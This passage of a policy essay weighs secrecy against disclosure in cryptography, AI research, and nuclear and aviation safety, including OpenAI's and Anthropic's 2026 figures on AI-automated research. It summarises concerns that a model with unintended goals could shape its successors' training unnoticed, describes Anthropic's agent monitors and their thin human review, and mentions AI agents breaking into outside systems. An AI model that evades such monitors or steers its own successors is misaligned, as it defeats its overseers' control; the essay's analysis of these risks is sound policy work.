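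The published DES standard contained tables of numbers that nobody would explain, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had used them to build in a secret weakness. Around 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently discovered differential cryptanalysis and published it. They found that DES resisted the method remarkably well and that small changes to the tables would have made it much weaker, so the secret design choices had protected users.

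But the critics had also complained, correctly, that the keys were too short. A US Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Experts could criticise the key length because it was public, but they could not assess the tables properly until the method was public too.

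The secrecy also left other people's ciphers exposed. A Japanese team published the cipher FEAL in 1987 without adequate protection against differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir showed how weak it was. Anyone who relied on such a cipher before 1990 was vulnerable to an agency that knew the method. The NSA may have seen this as an advantage. Coppersmith cited both dangers to ciphers and American advantage in explaining the secrecy, so it is hard to say how much of it was meant to protect users.

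The DES case supports keeping the 2026 findings secret less strongly than it first appears to. IBM repaired its algorithm before anyone adopted it, so its customers were safe while the secret lasted. But the AI companies' discoveries affect systems already in use, and the owners remain exposed until they replace those systems.

The secret may also not last as long. Differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for about 16 years, when few academics studied cryptography. A secret with about a 4% chance of being rediscovered each year has an even chance of lasting that long. If AI raised the yearly chance to 30%, the secret would have only a 17% chance of lasting five years, roughly how long the most urgent American migrations are supposed to take. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably well above 4% if OpenAI and Anthropic made similar discoveries at about the same time.

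### Withholding a model instead of a finding

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, withholding a tool that could produce many dangerous findings.

A developer can control a model more closely than a finding it has shared. It can record what each user asks, block some requests and end a partner's access, but it has no such control over someone who has read a description of a weakness. Restricting a model can also give the developer time to build safeguards that later allow a wider release, but delaying the publication of a finding will not repair the broken algorithm.

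But restricting a useful model, unlike keeping a finding secret, stops people from using a tool that could help protect them. A small software company outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software, even though its customers might be as exposed as those of Google or Microsoft. Anthropic decided whose software to protect first. It had reasons for starting with companies whose products billions of people use, but people in poorer countries and users of obscure software had no say.

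A developer that restricts a model still has to decide what to do with the model's discoveries. The Tech Portal reports that in July Anthropic published cryptographic results found by Mythos Preview, which was still restricted at the time. The results concerned HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption algorithm. Neither result affected a system in use. Publishing the HAWK result probably did more good than harm, because a weakness in a candidate is easiest to deal with before anyone adopts it.

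Restricting a model also does not prevent dangerous discoveries inside the company that built it. The research pause that the NSA reportedly requested would address this by limiting what OpenAI and Anthropic look for, but it would also stop two of the best-equipped groups from finding weaknesses in the new standards while the rest of the world is adopting them. A small team working with the NSA could continue the search, but the public would then depend on the agency to disclose a flaw it might prefer to exploit.

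## Publishing AI research when AI speeds up AI research

The cryptographic findings of 2026 were dangerous because attackers might use them. AI companies also make many discoveries whose only direct effect is a better model, and AI researchers published such discoveries freely for decades. But models can now do part of AI research, so a published training method may help every company that reads it find the next method sooner.

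### How publication narrowed

In an early mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The company dropped that phrase in 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who compared successive versions. That year it also issued a Charter, which Jack Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, included in his testimony to Congress in April. In the Charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

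In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The company released the model in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes. By the time it released the largest version, it had found minimal evidence of misuse.

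That result does not show whether the delay was worthwhile, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals. The delay also kept little secret, because OpenAI had published how it made the larger models it withheld. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University announced that they had built their own copy of the largest one. Leaks can also end a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

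When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The technical report gave test results and a long account of the model's risks, but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

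Google DeepMind had published more freely than most of its rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine Google releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017. Rivals built on it, and OpenAI named its GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models after it.

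Commercial interest and safety were both reasons for secrecy in these cases, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. A better test is whether a company withholds findings that would make its rivals safer without making them stronger. One DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

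### What an algorithmic secret is worth

A single discovery can greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the transformer outperformed a translation model from three years earlier with 61 times less training computation. Google had published the transformer's design, so anyone who read the paper could get the same gain without repeating the research.

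The value of a leak depends on how fast efficiency is growing. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a leak that gives a competitor t years of progress it lacked has the same effect as multiplying its computing power by gᵗ.

- If efficiency triples each year, six months of progress is worth 3^0.5, or about 1.7 times the computing power.
- If efficiency grows sixfold each year, six months of progress is worth 6^0.5, or about 2.4 times.

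A company with 100,000 chips could therefore train as if it had about 170,000 in the first case and about 240,000 in the second.

Nobody knows the current rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, nearly tripling efficiency each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, so a leak of six months of progress could have helped its recipient as much as having 1.3 to 2.3 times the computing power. The data ended in 2023, before AI did much AI research.

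The formula also treats every company alike. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, so a small laboratory would gain less from the same secret than a company with a large data centre. A competitor also gains less if it would soon have found the method itself, and more if it uses the extra efficiency to run more experiments and find other methods.

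Outsiders can judge how long secrets last by measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* measures the gap in scores instead, and puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The leading closed developers were even closer to one another. In a public contest where people choose the better of two answers, Anthropic scored 1,503 and fourth-placed OpenAI scored 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time.

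A short lag between companies doesn't prove that secrets leak quickly. The companies may be finding the same methods independently, and some may have caught up through adversarial distillation, which does not reveal a rival's training methods.

The lag is also longer than public comparisons suggest, because companies delay releasing their newest models. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when its unreleased models are included. A method used in an unreleased model may give the company a lead that outsiders can't see.

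### Sharing safety methods and keeping the rest

Holden Karnofsky argued for selective sharing in his 2022 essay *Racing Through a Minefield*, before he joined Anthropic. He imagined several developers approaching powerful AI, some more careful than others. A careful developer has reason to teach the others how to avoid accidents, but also teaching them how to build more powerful systems may bring the least careful closer to causing a disaster.

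Karnofsky proposed that developers widely share methods for reducing danger. They would be more selective about sharing demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI could be, because these might make a rival hurry. They would guard anything that would let a thief run a dangerous system.

Some safety methods also raise capability. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules.

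OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) The model trained this way also made up facts less often. The method then helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and competitors into AI.

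Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that the research had still done more good than harm. He thought other people would soon have found something similar, and that safety researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its failures. The size of the acceleration is a matter of judgement, because nobody can rerun those years without the papers. But the example shows that researchers' intentions are a poor guide to a method's effects. One stage of training still serves both capabilities and safety. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless.

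A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing what it shares about a method. Evidence that a common safeguard fails, or a test that detects deception, gives a rival little help in training a stronger model, while a complete training recipe gives a lot. The developer could also wait to share a recipe until its own newer models have moved beyond it, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's bargain shares only older knowledge. The delay would leave rivals without the safety benefit for months, which matters more if they are about to release a dangerous system.

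### The case for guarding secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for tighter secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, and thought automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In his view, the methods that made this possible would be among the most valuable secrets in the world. He thought they could soon give a developer the equivalent of ten or more times as much computing power. A tenfold gain is about two years of progress at a threefold annual rate.

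In his account, AI companies protected these secrets little better than ordinary start-ups protect theirs, so the Chinese government could steal them. He also argued that secrecy would help safety, because a country with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time to make automated research safe, while one with a lead of a few months would feel forced to rush. Good security takes years to build, so he wanted companies to start long before the secrets reached their full value.

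The argument assumes the leader will use its extra time to be cautious. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives some reason to expect this, but a company could equally use its lead to release sooner. Aschenbrenner was also mainly concerned with foreign spies, but the easiest people to exclude are outside scientists, who have no means of stealing anything.

Strict security inside a company also has drawbacks. A researcher who cannot read a colleague's results may repeat an error the colleague has already found, as Bothe did with German graphite. Safety staff are especially likely to need information from many teams, because a flaw may arise from how several parts of a system interact.

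### What secrecy about internal systems hides

A company can use a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examines what might go wrong in that time. Many checks on AI companies start when they release a product. Customers complain about faults, outside researchers probe the model, and regulators can see what it does. A company that uses its best model only for its own research avoids most of this scrutiny.

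Stix and colleagues worried that a model with unintended goals could influence the training of its successors, and that people might miss the problem because research was moving too quickly to follow. They also worried that a company whose AI improved itself in secret could gain economic and political power that no government knew how to limit, even if the models behaved perfectly. They proposed that companies extend their safety rules to internal use and tell selected outsiders, including governments, about these systems.

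Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagree about much else in AI policy but jointly argued for transparency in *Time* in 2024. They wanted developers to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, even in an unreleased model. They also wanted developers to publish the goals and rules they trained their models to follow, along with their reasons for thinking the models were safe. Finally, they called for legal protection for employees who reported dangers.

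None of these proposals requires a company to publish a training method, so a company could accept most of them and still keep the secrets that Aschenbrenner cared about. OpenAI already accepts part of the reasoning. Its 2026 principles call for society to deal with each new level of capability as it arrives, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. That would be hard to do if companies kept new capabilities secret.

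Direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI development is harder to share, because it may describe the methods that produced the speed-up. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot measure the speed-up and that only direct evidence from inside companies can. METR ran into this problem at Anthropic, where, according to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

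METR's agreement with Anthropic limited the damage from redactions. METR could say when the company had used its right to redact and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which they would not know if a company had edited the report silently.

Without agreements like this, the public depends on whatever companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls these releases "patchy" and warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It recommends collecting indicators of automated research more systematically.

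### What the two companies disclosed in September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published such indicators in September 2026 to show outsiders how close each was to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human help. OpenAI published first, on 6 September. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

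| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Running time of AI agents | Share of research work that AI leads |
| Method | Records of agent use | Ratings of internal work records on a scale from Epoch AI |
| Main result | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August | 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February |
| People's role | Over half of successful tasks worth 4–8 human hours needed someone to intervene | A person supervises the work that AI leads |

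OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday is based on eight-hour workdays, so it means about 25 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work. A researcher who left a single agent running day and night would produce nearly the same ratio. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

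OpenAI also used measures closer to research progress. Agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. Each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown. Agents produced more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Researchers also asked fewer questions in an internal technical support channel, apparently because agents had become good at solving those problems.

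A rule that slows work on one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole, and this may be the most useful finding for governments. In August, OpenAI limited the use of Astra, then an unreleased model, after early signs that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could report this at almost no commercial cost, and nobody outside the company could have discovered it.

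Eleven days later, Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which uses Epoch AI's scale. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated work from Slack messages and other internal documents. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

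These ratings involve more judgement than OpenAI's count of hours, but they come closer to what outsiders want to know. Anthropic used its own models to make them, and those models could share the company's blind spots. A small change in how a model divided a project into tasks could also change the percentage. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the outside reviewer METR criticised Anthropic's earlier reliance on a staff survey, because people answer such questions unreliably. It added that the company had overlooked the chance that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

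Anthropic also disclosed how it oversees its agents. About 30,000 of them were working on its main platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checked every action before it happened and blocked more than 20,000 decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. These numbers show that people do little of the oversight themselves, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

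In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the safety share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. This overlap between safety and capability research also makes selective sharing difficult. A company that counted the shared work as safety would report a higher safety share for the same research.

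### Whether the public or rivals learn more

The public probably learned more from the September figures than rivals did. Leading developers already knew that agents could write research code, and competitors learned nothing from the 26% figure about how to reach it. OpenAI did identify some tasks at which agents excel, such as fixing problems with research infrastructure, but rivals' engineers were likely to notice that themselves. The figures could still encourage rivals to invest more in automation by showing that two leading companies had made it work, a mild form of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

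The two companies' measures are also hard to compare. A rival cannot tell whether OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays put it ahead of Anthropic, which reports 26%, and so has less reason to race. Unfortunately, governments and the public cannot tell either. Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. If they all used one scale, both outsiders and the companies themselves could see who was ahead.

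OpenAI accepted that tradeoff in November, when Pachocki published a more revealing measure. Before developers train a language model to answer questions or write code, they train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and researchers average this over many tokens.

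OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of several models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but could not say what they would be.

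He proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He admitted that publication showed competitors how far OpenAI had progressed, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. A rival with a higher loss than OpenAI's would learn what loss to aim for, but not how to reach it.

Microsoft soon responded by reporting a loss of 0.819 for one of its models, which it said was close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that OpenAI's decision to publish such figures showed they could not be very commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic should publish its own. Mowshowitz thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing so until 14 December, because it had just sold shares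 to the public. But Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind".

A company that discloses first can prompt its rivals to disclose too, at least when the information is easy to match and the public is asking for it. Even so, loss is not a good basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns in later training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has produced many recent gains. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A company could therefore stop at an agreed loss and continue to build stronger systems.

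Comparing losses between different companies' models is also difficult. Microsoft could use OpenAI's test data because it had special access, and its model splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI's does. Most developers have neither advantage. They would need a common test set that none of them had used in training, and probably an independent organisation to keep it secret.

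## Sharing nuclear safety with rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each published its loss figures knowing that the other would see how far it had got. Governments and power companies have faced harder choices about what to share with rivals on nuclear technology. In the 1960s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to put better locks on weapons aimed at American cities. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American electricity companies began telling one another about their mistakes.

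### Locks for an enemy's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The soldiers holding the weapon cannot arm it until someone higher up sends them the code, so a thief or a rogue officer could not use it. American officials wanted these locks because they had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with few American guards. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit the locks to the weapons in Europe.

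An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as disastrous for the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. American physicists had withheld the fission papers to stop an enemy from copying their work, but McNaughton hoped the Soviets would copy the idea of the locks. He did not reveal the designs. Soviet engineers could build their own lock without them, and nothing in the speech would have helped anyone defeat the American version. The Soviet Union did later use coded locks, though it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

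The United States was less forthcoming with other countries. It refused to help China with the locks in the 1990s, and after 2001 it withheld the technology from Pakistan but paid for other ways to secure Pakistani weapons. Yet American and Russian weapons scientists worked closely together on nuclear security after the Soviet Union collapsed, so rivalry alone does not explain who got help.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding looked for a better explanation in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews his study, he found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex device usually takes know-how that nobody has fully written down. Experts from both countries then have to work together, and each side risks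 exposing secrets. An expert who helps fit a modern lock to another country's weapon may learn how that weapon is wired. The hosts may learn enough about the lock to attack the helper's own weapons, or may suspect that the helper has hidden a way to disable theirs.

Technical help of this kind therefore depends on relationships that take years to build and can end quickly. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the United States and China began cooperating on nuclear matters soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. He describes China as a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States as far ahead and eager to collaborate. But contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee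 accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The countries later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition had derailed the official work by the time experts from both sides met there in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that helped organise the meeting.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks for advice about AI. It accepts that the United States may want to protect itself by making a competitor's AI safer, but warns that technical help could also make that AI more capable. It suggests that cooperating on incident reporting or risk management procedures may be safer. It also argues that experts should start meeting early, because later cooperation may depend on whether they already know one another.

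AI companies can also share some safety methods without working together, while others require closer cooperation. Once Anthropic disclosed that a monitoring system checks every action its agents take, a rival could copy the idea without help. Getting such a monitor to catch a new model's subtler failures might require engineers from both companies to study the model together, which would expose far more information. So the safety methods easiest to share may be the ones rivals could most easily have worked out themselves.

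Sharing even a simple safety idea can do less good than expected if the recipient responds by taking more risks, as AI companies might with shared safety methods. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may be more willing to spread the weapons widely or give them to more military units. The United States judged that better Soviet control of nuclear weapons was worth this risk.

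### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

The electricity companies had a simpler problem. They were not enemies, and the information they failed to share would have revealed almost nothing of commercial value.

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, water carries heat away from the core, which contains the nuclear fuel, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve opens and should then close again. If the valve sticks open, coolant escapes, the pressure falls and the water starts to boil. Steam can push water up into the tank where operators read the water level, so the gauge shows plenty of water while the reactor is losing it.

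This happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio. Its reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island, according to Devanney, in *A Little Background*, and was still working up to full power. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a record held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, gives the sequence:

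1. A false signal cut off the water supply to one of the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor.
2. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open.
3. Within six minutes the reactor's cooling water had reached boiling point, while the level gauge rose to its maximum.
4. About 25 minutes later an operator realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it.

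The high water level had meanwhile misled the operators into interrupting the emergency cooling, according to BTW Media. The core was not damaged. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, later compared the two events in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* and found that they had begun almost identically.

Several organisations knew enough to warn others. NRC's *Loss of Reactor Coolant Pressure* (1977) records that the plant's owner reported the event to the regulator's Chicago office. Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, knew that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants but had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency cooling on, but the warning got lost inside the company. The regulator also had trouble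 passing on what it knew.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was close to full power, and they did not close off the leak for more than two hours. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost a reactor that had entered commercial service only three months earlier.

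Nobody had the job of recognising that an event at one plant mattered to another and making sure that the second plant acted. Commercial rivalry cannot explain much of this failure, because the owners of the two plants sold electricity in different states and had no reason to hide a faulty valve from each other. AI companies could agree to share near-misses and still fail in the same way if nobody who receives a warning has to report what they did about it.

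### How the power companies policed one another

The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979 to do that job. Joining is legally voluntary, but every American company with a nuclear power plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Members must report significant events to INPO. Its analysts look for patterns and send the other members warnings and recommended changes. INPO's inspectors later check whether each plant has made those changes, so a plant that received a report like the one from Davis-Besse would have to explain how it had responded. INPO also exchanges operating data with foreign plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

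INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other companies, who know from their own work where a plant is likely to cut corners. In 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO rates each plant but keeps the rating from the public. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but people who live near a badly rated plant do not learn that the industry has concerns about it.

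INPO uses the ratings to put pressure on senior executives. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it invites them to a conference every year and, in a closed session, shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst. A chief executive can ignore an inspector's letter more easily than peers who know that his plant is last. Insurers add financial pressure because, according to Camacho, they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

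Each company also has a direct stake in the others' conduct. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear liability, all licensed operators must contribute if a major accident costs more than the responsible company's insurance covers. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, argues that this gave operators a strong reason to monitor one another. They also feared that another accident could turn voters against every plant in the country.

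The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed well over one hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of these changes. The title refers to the companies' shared exposure. Rees presents INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling before the accident.

Peer pressure was not always enough, however. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not make sufficient changes. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors about the company's recovery plans, and the company replaced its leaders. INPO could not close a reactor itself, but companies took its advice more seriously when they knew the regulator could.

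Aviation built its system around reports from individuals. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *ASRS* explains that United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines. In 1976 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA to run it, because pilots would not trust a regulator with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA gives those who file them some protection from penalties, though not for crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. NASA had processed 500,000 reports by 2001 and issued about 4,000 alerts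 by 2002. Anyone can ask to search the collection, so an airline's competitors can learn as much from its pilots' mistakes as the airline can.

### The evidence that accidents fell

Both industries became much safer. Camacho reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, says that an airline disaster happened every year or so in the 1970s, but that airlines recently went about 15 years without one. It is harder to show how much of this improvement came from sharing information.

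Even the nuclear record is weaker evidence than it seems, because serious accidents are so rare. American commercial reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before Three Mile Island, and have run for about 4,500 since. If the danger had never changed and only one such accident was ever going to happen, the chance of it falling in the earlier period would be 500 divided by 5,000, or 10%. It is therefore unlikely, but possible, that the lack of another such accident since then is due to luck.

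More frequent events give better evidence. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American operator had joined INPO, so researchers had no American plants outside it for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also led to more regulations and stricter enforcement. Some of the improvement probably came from operators' growing experience and better training.

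Davis-Besse shows how much INPO could miss. In June 1985 an operator's error and several equipment failures cut off the water to both steam generators, and the reactor again lost coolant through its relief valve. UCS (2005), a paper by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, cites the regulator's estimate that the core could have been uncovered within 37 minutes if the operators had not intervened. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

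Aviation's record has similar limits. After the 1974 crash, airliners had to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the industry improved approach procedures and training, as ALPA's *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025) recounts. These changes addressed the cause of the crash and may have saved more lives than the reporting system. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, since it could rise because flying has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to report. FAA guidance warns that many people never report, and that some who do mainly want to reduce their own blame.

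Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* stresses that the 1974 crash came only six weeks after the near-miss. A national system that took two months to analyse a report would have been too late to prevent it. AI companies may have even less time, since several can release new models within a few weeks of one another.

People at Davis-Besse and at United had information that might have prevented a later accident, and both industries then built channels for sharing such information. These cases are good evidence that such channels can prevent particular accidents, but they do not show how many accidents the channels have prevented.

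### Whether AI companies could build an INPO

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power as models for AI and concludes that voluntary safety schemes can play an important part in governing it. AI companies share some of the conditions that made INPO work but lack others.

| Condition | American nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier developers in 2026 |
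|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Probably, through public opinion and new laws |
| Competition for customers | Little, since most had local monopolies | Intense |
| Regulator | Can inspect plants and shut them | No US agency has comparable powers over AI models |
| Membership | Every operator | Most leading developers, but not SpaceXAI |

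AI companies have reason to fear one another's accidents. If one developer's model caused a disaster, governments would be unlikely to restrict only that developer, and customers might distrust all such models. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems made this danger less hypothetical. But AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so none has to help pay for a competitor's disaster. A company might also hope to win the customers that a careless rival loses.

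Nuclear operators lost little by cooperating because they had local monopolies. In 1979 a power company in Ohio could not take customers from one in Pennsylvania, and state regulators usually let companies recover reasonable safety costs through their prices. INPO survived after several states introduced competition in electricity generation from the late 1990s, so monopoly may matter more for starting such a body than for keeping it going. Safety also saved the operators money. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. AI companies would also save money by preventing safety failures if those failures interrupted their business, but they lose no money from a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone.

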